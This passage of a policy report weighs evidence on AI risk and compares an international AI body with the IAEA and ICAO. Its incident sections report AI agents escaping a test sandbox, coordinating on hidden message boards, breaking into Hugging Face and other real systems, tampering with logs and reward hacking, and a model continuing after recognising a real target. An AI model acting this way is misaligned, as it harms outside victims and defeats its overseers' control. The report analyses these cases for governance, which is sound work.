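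A model that takes no forbidden actions in testing may still take them in use. If a developer runs 300 tests and sees no forbidden action, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, because a model that misbehaved 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300. Given a million similar tasks a day, such a model could misbehave 10,000 times. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and a model that avoids one kind of shortcut may still take another.

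Independent testers have also seen AI models take actions nobody requested. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in July 2026 AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, some directed at real people outside the simulation. The overall rate, about 8% of runs, combines results from seven models and does not describe any one of them.

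Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to recognise when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in tests, and that developers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release. A model that behaves well only when observed would look safer than it is. A model could also look more dangerous than it is if it took a forbidden action in a test because it had concluded that the setting was artificial and nobody could be hurt.

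Developers' overall risk ratings have to account for this problem. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning signs in that model and repeated an earlier judgement that Claude Fable 5 posed a "very low" risk from misalignment. A month later, the company's *Risk Report* called it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment. It gives four arguments for this, each concluding only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

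Several modest arguments can together make a strong case if they are independent. These may not be, because a model that reliably recognised tests could undermine more than one of them. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limit of its assessment, that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

To cause a catastrophe, a model that often takes forbidden actions in a test would also have to escape detection, keep running after people tried to stop it, and gain enough influence over computers, money or people to do great damage. The tests described here show that some models will break a rule to complete a task, but not that a model has a lasting goal of its own or could defeat a determined effort to shut it down.

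### What no laboratory can test

Concentration of power has no comparable test, since much of the danger is structural. Researchers could test whether a model would help with an obviously unlawful order, but not whether judges and generals would resist a president. A ranking based only on tests would therefore omit this risk, although the Delphi panel put it near the top.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if AI is more persuasive than any human expert, the companies that build it could gain influence by deciding which positions it will defend, even if every political party could use the same models. The persuasion experiments did not measure whether any company would do this, or whether the public would notice.

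Military decisions are similarly hard to test. An army can check whether software identifies targets correctly, but an exercise cannot fully reproduce how commanders would treat an AI warning when they believed missiles were on the way. Cyberattacks are much easier to study because researchers can copy a network, run the same attack many times and score the results automatically. They would probably rank near the top of any list of risks based on tests, partly because they are dangerous and partly because they are easy to measure.

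## What incidents in 2025 and 2026 show

Since late 2025, AI companies and the UK's AISI have reported AI systems attacking real organisations rather than simulated networks, sometimes because people told them to and sometimes during tests that went wrong. The reported damage was to data and computer systems, and was far below the scale of an extreme risk.

### An espionage campaign that used Claude

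Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 organisations worldwide, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and broke into a small number of their targets. Anthropic has high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

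People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each attack, while Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work. Claude sometimes invented login details or claimed to have found secret information that was actually public. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The campaign is good evidence that skilled attackers find AI useful, but it doesn't show how much uplift they got, because a state-sponsored group might have broken into the same organisations without Claude, only more slowly. California's test of "meaningful human oversight" could also be hard to apply in a case like this, since lawyers could argue over whether half a dozen human decisions are enough.

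### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known case of an AI attack that nobody ordered took place in July 2026, against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, and had reduced the models' protections for the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running mainly on an unreleased research model got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face while looking for information that would help them pass the test.

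Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises for METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately used an unapproved message board between 7 and 13 July. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 agents took part in the attack.

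The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained complete control of one. They obtained credentials for the company's messaging system and a limited amount of private data, and they copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says the events did not affect its products or its customers' data.

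OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage, and security staff repaired the system and let testing resume. The people leading that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new message board. A security alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to investigate.

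By then Hugging Face had already found the intrusion. It published a notice on 16 July and reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and told Hugging Face and the public the next day.

### Other tests that reached real targets

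Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's announcement. It found that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations since April. In each case, the model was asked to find hidden information on a supposedly fictional network and was told there was no internet access. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that runs such tests, had left a live connection open (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*).

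In the worst incident, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of an organisation's working data and continued after recognising that the system was real. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded within an hour. An internal research model stopped once it concluded its target was real.

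In a test by Irregular, an OpenAI model also broke into a real website because the site had the same name as the fictional target. OpenAI (2026) says the model appeared to mistake the site for part of the simulation.

In AISI's own incident, which involved a different setup, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately connected them to the internet so that they could download tools, but had not told them what else they could do there. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two (Schneier, 2026, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*). AISI contained the activity within about an hour of noticing unusual data transfers. It says the attempts failed and caused no harm that it knows of (quoted in Willison, 2026).

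Meta has admitted to a similar failure, according to ITPro. OpenAI found more cases when it reviewed past activity. Since May, its agents had used DSEWiki, an obscure German-language programming wiki, as another message board. They kept posting after its administrator began deleting their pages, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside parties about its models' behaviour. OpenAI also found that agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services.

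### Careless engineering or loss of control

Readers disagree about whether the reports show poor security or AI that is becoming hard to control. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, objects that the phrase "going rogue" shifts the blame from OpenAI's experiment to its model. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*, which quotes him, notes that OpenAI had instructed the model to attempt advanced attacks. Security experts doubt that the model could have escaped without a flaw in the test environment.

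Other facts support the engineering explanation. OpenAI had evidence of the problem about six weeks before the break-in. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI had therefore given persistent agents problems that might have been unsolvable and no acceptable way to give up. Anthropic's breaches depended on a connection that should not have existed, and its models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, according to PBS. A properly closed network and a quick response to alarms would probably have prevented most of the damage.

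In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI called the Hugging Face case "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of one way people could lose control of AI. The panel is concerned that training produced agents whose goals conflicted with those of the people running the test. No person directed the agents' individual steps. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but would serve the goal. Agents also tried to tamper with logs to make their cheating look legitimate.

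OpenAI's investigation partly supports this explanation. During training, a model is rewarded for completing tasks and may learn to earn the reward in ways its developer did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. In one training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common, and training then reinforced them. Many agents already had the correct answers but kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they wrongly expected the grader to check how they had found those answers. The continued attacks earned them no extra points. Better network security would have blocked this behaviour but would not have removed its cause.

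In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel accepts much of the engineering case, saying the immediate lesson is that OpenAI's safeguards left out basic cybersecurity practices. Its greater concern is that more capable agents could understand the safeguards and plan around them. It does not estimate the probability of a severe loss of control.

Part of the dispute is about what to call the agents' behaviour. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* argues that the agents had no goals of their own because they were trying to complete an assigned task. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* replies that misalignment was always likely to look like this, with an AI pursuing its task by means that nobody wanted. The choice of words doesn't change the damage to Hugging Face, but it matters for legal responsibility. Nguyen,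 Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour instead of management's decisions may build OpenAI's defence for it.

The agents at OpenAI clearly acted against the intentions of the people responsible for them. Loss of control also requires that those people cannot reliably stop the agents. The evidence for this is weaker, because OpenAI began stopping the test runs the day it discovered what was happening. The agents had continued for weeks mainly because nobody understood what they were doing, and nobody had made a determined effort to shut them down. They were also less united than the word "swarm" suggests, since some interfered with one another's work and a minority refused to take part.

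The July repair is weak evidence for either side. The agents got around it within days, but the people who made it did not know what they were trying to prevent. A fairer test would check whether agents still escape from well-designed environments whose staff are watching for this behaviour. Training may also help, if Astra's clean record on impossible tasks holds up outside OpenAI's own tests.

Better isolation, monitoring and incident reports make sense under either explanation, so a government can require them before the dispute is settled. The dispute matters more when a government is deciding whether to slow the development of stronger models. Developers can fix ordinary failures as they go, but if training keeps producing agents that look for ways around new protections, it may be safer to wait until researchers understand how to prevent that.

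### Why the incidents give no reliable rate

Most of these cases became public because a company chose to look for them and publish what it found. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Anthropic's review followed OpenAI's disclosure. Two of the three victims in that review had not noticed the intrusion, so the public might never have learned of it without the review. A company that searches its records thoroughly will appear to have more incidents than one that does not. Anthropic can see only how people use its own models, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately may leave no record with any developer.

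Companies also lack a common definition of an incident. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and announced its role a day after discovering it. According to SiliconANGLE, it regarded the wiki activity as another example of misalignment that it had already described in its research. It did not disclose that activity for weeks (Collins, 2026, *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*). The distinction made sense inside the company, but the wiki activity still left the site's administrator with unwanted pages to delete.

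Even when testers publish both the number of incidents and the number of runs, their rates may not be comparable. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006 in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. AISI found 10 in 122, or about one in 12, almost 2,000 times Anthropic's rate. But AISI counted failed attempts, while Anthropic's figure covers successful break-ins. AISI also connected its agents to the internet on purpose, while many of Anthropic's runs may never have had a live connection. If only 600 had one, for example, Anthropic's rate would be one in 100.

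Incident records can also mislead a government that uses them to rank risks. A break-in leaves traces on computers that the victim or the developer of the attacking AI may find, but a gradual concentration of power may never produce a single reportable event. Counting incidents would therefore bias the ranking towards cyberattack and loss of control.

### Telling victims in other countries

The delays before disclosure varied from days to months.

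| Case | Began | Noticed by the developer or tester | Who was told | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage through Claude | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | Affected organisations and authorities, over the next ten days | 13 November 2025 |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 19 July | Hugging Face, 21 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Breaches in Anthropic's tests | April 2026 | 23–24 July | Irregular and two of the three victims, 27 July | 30 July |
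| AISI's live-internet test | 25 July 2026 | 28 July | OpenAI, 3 August | By 4 August |

Anthropic told the victims within days of finding the breaches, but the earliest breach had happened about three months before. The company was still trying to reach one organisation when it published its account. A notification deadline would not have shortened most of that delay, because nobody had yet examined the records.

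Several of these incidents crossed borders or could easily have done so. The espionage campaign had targets around the world, including government agencies, and an American company decided whom to notify "as appropriate". Agents under test at an American company disturbed the German-language wiki, a small website with no connection to the company. On 31 July, Thailand's computer emergency team published its own warning about the OpenAI case, *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (ThaiCERT, 2026), which drew on what the company had chosen to disclose.

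No international agreement requires an AI developer to tell a victim abroad that its system has caused harm, or requires the developer's government to tell the victim's government. National rules only partly fill this gap. Incident reports under California's law go to the state and are not automatically shared with a foreign company or wiki administrator. Nguyen and colleagues report that by early November 2026 a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and attorneys general in several states were examining the Hugging Face case. These bodies write or enforce American law, so victims elsewhere would depend largely on what the investigators chose to publish.

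The UN panel adds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Pooling reports could help Anthropic's testers, for instance, learn from a failure at AISI before repeating it. But investigators need much more than a report to explain why a failure happened. According to The Decoder, METR says they should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Companies might resist giving foreign officials that much access. An international body that ran its own tests would also have to avoid AISI's mistake, since public testers can endanger outsiders too.

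A duty to notify would require less, but governments would have to agree on what triggers it and when the deadline starts. At OpenAI, the deadline could have started in late May, when staff first saw the forbidden communication, or on 20 July, when they linked it to Hugging Face. Governments could agree on these rules and exchange emergency contacts without creating an inspectorate. An incident registry, which some scientists have proposed, would need permanent staff to compare reports and protect confidential details.

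## The record of the atomic energy agency

The inspectorate that OpenAI proposed in 2023 would have to enter the places where companies build AI, whereas a registry of incidents would rely on what governments and companies chose to report. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has sent inspectors to nuclear sites for more than 60 years, so both supporters and critics of an AI agency cite its record.

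### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States first proposed a much stronger body. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, called for an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and refused to give up its veto. The negotiations failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

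President Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. The IAEA's Statute, which took effect in 1957, requires the agency to spread the benefits of nuclear energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help does not serve a military purpose. At first the agency could inspect only the plants and material that a government had agreed to place under its supervision.

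The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, turned these limited inspections into a general bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. In return they gained a right to civil nuclear technology. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

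Civil nuclear technology gave states a good incentive to accept inspection, but it could also help them build a bomb. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

### How nuclear safeguards work

Most inspections follow the same sequence:

1. Declaration: The state tells the agency what nuclear material it has and where, and supplies the designs of its plants.
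2. Material accounting: Inspectors compare the plant's records with what they can count, weigh and measure. If a store held 100 kg, received 30 kg and shipped 20 kg, it should now hold 110 kg. If inspectors find only 104 kg, the operator has to explain the other 6 kg.
3. Seals and cameras: These cover the time between visits. A seal does not stop anyone from opening a container, but it shows that someone has.
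4. Inspection: Inspectors visit the plant, check the seals and take samples, in which a laboratory can find tiny traces of uranium or plutonium.
5. Referral: If a state breaks its obligations, the agency's board of 35 countries can find it in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) explains that any binding decision then needs nine votes on the Council and no veto from a permanent member.

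The agency plans this work around a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough material to make one bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki used about 6 kg of plutonium, and the agency's figure allows for losses in manufacture.

The agency also sets deadlines for detecting a diversion, based on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. It aims to detect a missing significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium or unused highly enriched uranium, three months for material in spent reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

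Iran's stockpile shows how the two measures work together. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% in June 2025. If all of it were enriched to 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between 10 and 11 significant quantities. Inspectors should therefore check it about once a month, but by mid-November 2026 they had not done so for 17 months.

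### What the agency covers

The IAEA had 178 member states in September 2024, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). The agency spent roughly 150 million euros a year from its regular budget on verification in the early 2020s, and employed fewer than 300 inspectors. They spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or about 11 days for each of the more than 1,300 sites the agency covers.

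Equipment partly makes up for the agency's lack of staff. In 2025 the agency verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

The agency applied nuclear safeguards in 190 states that year. According to an Egyptian news report, El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, the agency concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states remained in peaceful use. For another 95, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. It could draw no conclusion for 11 states with little or no nuclear material, because they still use a simplified agreement that the board identified as a weakness in 2005.

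### Iraq and the limits of declarations

The distinction between "all" and "declared" material is largely a result of what happened in Iraq. Iraq had joined the NPT, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly checked the material it declared and found it in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at a site the inspectors visited. The agency learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access.

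Accounting could not have revealed this programme, because all the declared material was accounted for. In 1997 the agency's board therefore approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement under which a state gives inspectors more information and access to more places, often at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can then look for signs of undeclared activities.

States can refuse to sign an Additional Protocol, and without one in force the agency cannot say that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. By 2025, 138 of the 182 states with full inspection agreements had one in force.

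### North Korea and the limits of detection

The agency's inspectors began work in North Korea in 1992, and their samples soon indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the agency asked to see two more sites, North Korea refused and threatened to leave the NPT. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium programme in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

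The agency had warned about North Korea more than ten years before the test, but other governments were unable or unwilling to force the country to comply, so better instruments would not have changed the outcome much. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists readiness to return to North Korea among the agency's priorities.

### Iran up to late 2026

Iran's record includes both kinds of failure. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024), Akash Wasil, a researcher on AI and national security, recounts how whistleblowers revealed Iran's first secret nuclear programme. The agency then inspected it and found violations. After the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions. These helped bring about a deal in 2015, under which Iran limited its nuclear work and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The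 United States left the deal in 2018.

Iran also started and stopped applying the Additional Protocol as its relations with other governments changed. According to the IAEA (2025), Iran applied it voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006, resumed in January 2016 and stopped again in February 2021. During the second period, in 2019 and 2020, inspectors visited three places that Iran had not declared, and IAEA laboratories found particles of man-made uranium in samples from each. Iran gave no credible explanation despite years of questions.

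On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain undeclared material and activities. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in soon afterwards. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. A new agreement in September 2025 allowed some inspections to resume, but Iran declared it void on 20 November, according to the chronology in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). A second war began in February 2026.

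On 9 September 2026, 15 months after the finding of non-compliance, the board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. It had postponed the decision three times. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto action by the Council. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) therefore describes action as unlikely, although the same kind of report led to sanctions after 2006.

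*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the quarter before November. The agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News). This does not mean that Iran has diverted any. Iran denies seeking a bomb, and the missing uranium may be under the rubble.

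Iran's ambassador in Vienna blames the bombing for the agency's loss of knowledge, according to Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. He objects to demands for detailed information about sites that other countries have attacked. Western governments reply that there is no technical barrier to the inspectors' return. Whoever is right, a government asked to give an international agency details of its data centres might worry about who else would use that information.

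The table separates what the agency detected from what other governments then did about it.

| Case | Did the agency detect it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's secret programme before 1991 | No | Defeat in war exposed it |
| North Korea's undeclared plutonium, 1992 | Yes | A temporary freeze, then withdrawal and a bomb |
| Iran's first secret programme | Not until whistleblowers revealed it | Sanctions, then the 2015 deal |
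| Iran's undeclared sites, 2019–2020 | Yes, though years after much of the activity | A report to the Security Council in 2026, with action unlikely |
| Iran's enriched uranium since June 2025 | It cannot check | Demands for access, so far refused |

The Additional Protocol responded to failures of detection, but no comparable reform has dealt with failures of enforcement, because the agency cannot punish anyone and depends on powerful states to act. Wasil finds the same weakness in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for breaking the ban on chemical weapons. Disagreement in the Security Council blocked stronger measures.

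The cases above are exceptions in a system that covers almost every country. Most states that could have built nuclear weapons have not done so. Inspections are only part of the reason, since alliances, cost and public opinion also held governments back. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis, two experts on security and technology, call the agency's inspections "extraordinarily successful" apart from Iraq. They wrote this in June 2023, when the agency could still check Iran's enriched uranium.

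### Whether AI is enough like nuclear material

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, reject the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for governing AI. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is hard to make and leaves measurable traces. AI is essentially software with many uses, and open-source models make it even harder to contain.

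Copying makes the agency's methods hard to adapt to AI models. Material accounting works because a thief who takes 6 kg of uranium leaves 6 kg less in the store. Copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, so an inspector who counted the files would find nothing missing.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, replies that inspectors could instead monitor how a model is made. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and a stolen chip does leave a gap in the stock. Belfield cites a projection that by 2030 the largest training run could use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Many steps in making AI hardware also depend on only one to three companies, whereas the nuclear-related goods under export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

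This is a good answer for the training of the largest models, provided that inspectors can count the chips and tell how they are being used. It is weaker for models that already exist, because a published or stolen model can run on far less hardware than it took to train. An agency that tracked chips could help with the danger that a leading developer loses control of a new system, but it would do much less to stop a terrorist from using an old open-weight model to work on a pathogen.

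A fixed threshold would also become outdated faster in AI than in nuclear energy. The agency can keep its 25 kg threshold because the physics of uranium does not change. Ho and colleagues cite a tenfold fall in AI's compute needs every two years. If the uranium needed for a bomb fell at that rate, it would drop from 25 kg to a quarter of a gram in ten years. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less well founded if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, removed the need for giant data centres.

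Private companies lead in AI, a difference from nuclear technology that Guterres pointed out to the Security Council in 2023. This is less of an obstacle to inspection than it seems, because the IAEA already inspects privately owned nuclear plants. Governments have agreed to admit its inspectors and can require the owners to cooperate. Belfield estimates that an AI regime could concentrate on 5 to 10 companies. But their governments would still have to be willing to impose inspections, which is harder when they see those companies as a source of national power.

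Critics also say that states do not agree on the danger. Wasil points out that the atomic bombings of 1945 made the nuclear threat obvious, while experts still dispute whether, when and how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic or existential risk from AI. The tests and break-ins of 2026 have since strengthened the evidence for some steps towards such a disaster, but none has shown a complete path to one. Belfield concedes that scientists disagree about future systems, but thinks governments already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security. Belfield also expects testing to settle more of the dispute.

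Agreement on the danger would help, but the nuclear case suggests it is not enough. Everyone in the Baruch negotiations knew what had happened to Hiroshima ten months earlier, but the talks still failed because neither side trusted the other to disarm or to judge violations fairly. The agency that states later created asked much less of the great powers and offered other countries something they wanted.

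That bargain would be hard to repeat for AI. The NPT mainly restricts countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civil sites to open to inspectors. The United States and China own most of the known computing power for AI, so an AI agency would have to inspect them to be of much use. Each has a Security Council veto and could block a penalty against itself. They also need rewards such as access to chips or models less than other countries do, because they already have the leading companies. An agency modelled on the IAEA would therefore have the least authority over the countries where companies train most frontier models.

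### The time it took to gain powers

Supporters of an AI agency often point out that the IAEA started small. Belfield notes that the agency's first inspection rules, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that many governments now accept intrusive inspections. An AI agency could start by comparing national tests and add powers later, so early weakness would not prove that the idea had failed.

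But the IAEA gained those powers slowly, and some gaps remain. The Statute came 11 years after the Baruch Plan, the NPT took effect 13 years later, and the Additional Protocol followed after another 27. At the end of 2025, three countries that had joined the treaty without nuclear weapons had yet to bring their required inspection agreements into force.

After the NPT opened for signature, states took almost three years to agree on a standard text for full inspections. Governments may not have that long to agree on rules for AI. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow more than a hundredfold in three years. Nobody knows whether the trend will last, but an AI agency that negotiated as slowly could easily finish its first rules after the systems they described were obsolete.

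Governments today have some advantages over the diplomats of 1946, since they can copy the IAEA's working methods and several already have institutes that test frontier models. These advantages save time on technical preparation but do less to speed up the slowest part of setting up nuclear inspections, which was persuading states to let inspectors look where they had something to hide. The IAEA gained its widest powers only after Iraq had shown that the old ones did not work, and fortunately Iraq had not yet built a bomb. An AI agency could not count on a similar warning before an irreversible disaster.

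## The record of the aviation and financial-crime bodies

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) examine governments rather than companies, and neither can fine a government that falls short. ICAO relies on countries with large air travel markets to impose economic consequences for a bad result, and FATF relies on banks to do the same.

### How ICAO writes its standards

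The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) grew out of a conference in Chicago where 52 countries negotiated rules for civil flying. The resulting treaty, the Chicago Convention of 7 December 1944, now has 193 member states. It sets general principles, such as each state's control over its own airspace, and leaves technical detail to annexes that ICAO can amend without a new treaty. The annexes contain standards, which states are supposed to follow, and recommended practices, which are advisory.

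David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz explain how a standard comes about in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of essays by outside experts:

1. A panel of technical specialists drafts it.
2. A commission of 19 members reviews the draft.
3. ICAO's Council, which has 36 member states, adopts it by a two-thirds vote.
4. All members then have three months to object. Unless a majority does, the standard takes effect four months after the Council's vote.

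A state that does not intend to follow part of a standard can notify ICAO of a "difference". This lets countries stay in the system when they disagree with a rule or cannot afford it. But other states may eventually refuse to accept airlines from a country that files a difference.

ICAO has produced shared requirements for flight recorders, collision-warning equipment and the carriage of lithium batteries. It has done much less well where its members' interests conflict. It moved so slowly on aircraft emissions that the European Union created its own scheme, and China and Russia declined to join the voluntary phase of ICAO's. After the attacks of September 2001, governments also increasingly set their own rules on aviation security. AI negotiators would face both shared and conflicting interests, since no state wants an AI disaster but several want to be ahead of the others.

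### How the audits work

ICAO began auditing all its members only in 1999, 55 years after the convention. Its auditors check whether a government has suitable laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines and fixing safety problems.

The score is the percentage of applicable questions that a state answers satisfactorily. The 2020 edition had 790 questions. If 750 of them applied to a state and it answered 600 satisfactorily, it would score 80%.

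ICAO announced in July 2026 that the world average had reached 69% in 2025. Its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* covers 159 states, whose average rose from 62.47% to 68.67% in the ten years to 2024. The state's score rose in 50 repeat audits, by an average of about 21 points, but fell in 39, by an average of about 15.

States have also improved their rules faster than their enforcement. Between 2014 and 2024, average scores for laws, regulations, organisation, staff and technical guidance rose by 9.6 points, while scores for licensing, surveillance and fixing safety problems rose by about 3.7. In western and central Africa, states averaged 83% for their aviation laws in 2024 but 36% for resolving the problems that inspectors find.

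Some scores are also old. ICAO (2026) lists airport oversight scores of 98% for South Korea and 84% for North Korea, both from audits in 2008. States can ask to postpone an audit, and seven audits or follow-up visits were put off in 2025, including one to Canada. In ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), Serkan Simitcioglu, who helps run the programme, sees a need to explore time limits on old results. If an AI body audited governments this rarely, it could be judging them on how they had regulated models several generations old.

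### Thailand's ten-year recovery

On 18 June 2015 ICAO put a red flag beside Thailand's name on its website. In January ICAO auditors had recorded 572 findings there and classed 33 as significant safety concerns, ICAO's term for failures of government oversight that create an immediate risk. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* cautions that such a concern does not necessarily mean that a particular airline is unsafe.

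The Thai government broke up its aviation department that October. A new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT), took over safety oversight, while another department kept responsibility for the airports. CAAT hired and trained inspectors, brought in British experts and made every airline that flew abroad apply for a new certificate. CAAT's *How Thailand lifts the red flag status* (2017) records that airlines without one had to suspend international flights on 1 September 2017. Nine airlines had qualified by then.

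| Date | Event | Thailand's score |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | ICAO's audit | 34.2% |
| October 2017 | ICAO removes the red flag | 41.5% |
| May 2019 | Result of a second follow-up visit | 65.1% |
| January 2022 | ICAO changes its questions | 61.6% |
| September 2025 | New full audit | 88.0% |

The first three scores come from CAAT, the fourth from Asian Aviation's *CAAT* and the last from a paper ICAO published on Thailand's experience. ICAO removed the red flag while Thailand still had 463 open findings, because the flag concerned only the 33 most urgent. The fall in 2022 followed a change in the audit questions, so scores from different years are not strictly comparable.

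The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded Thailand in 2015 and did not restore its top rating until 22 April 2025, seven and a half years after ICAO had removed the flag. Until then, Thai airlines could not start or expand services to the United States, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). The FAA also carried out its own reassessment, which began in November 2024 and produced 36 findings for Thailand to correct, according to CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade*.

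Thailand had strong reasons to comply, since tourism is a large part of its economy. The Thai government's *Thailand's Aviation Authority Achieves Major Milestones in 2025* says the recovery also lets Thai airlines expand to South Korea, Japan and Hong Kong. A country whose airlines rarely fly abroad would lose much less by not complying.

### Where the penalties come from

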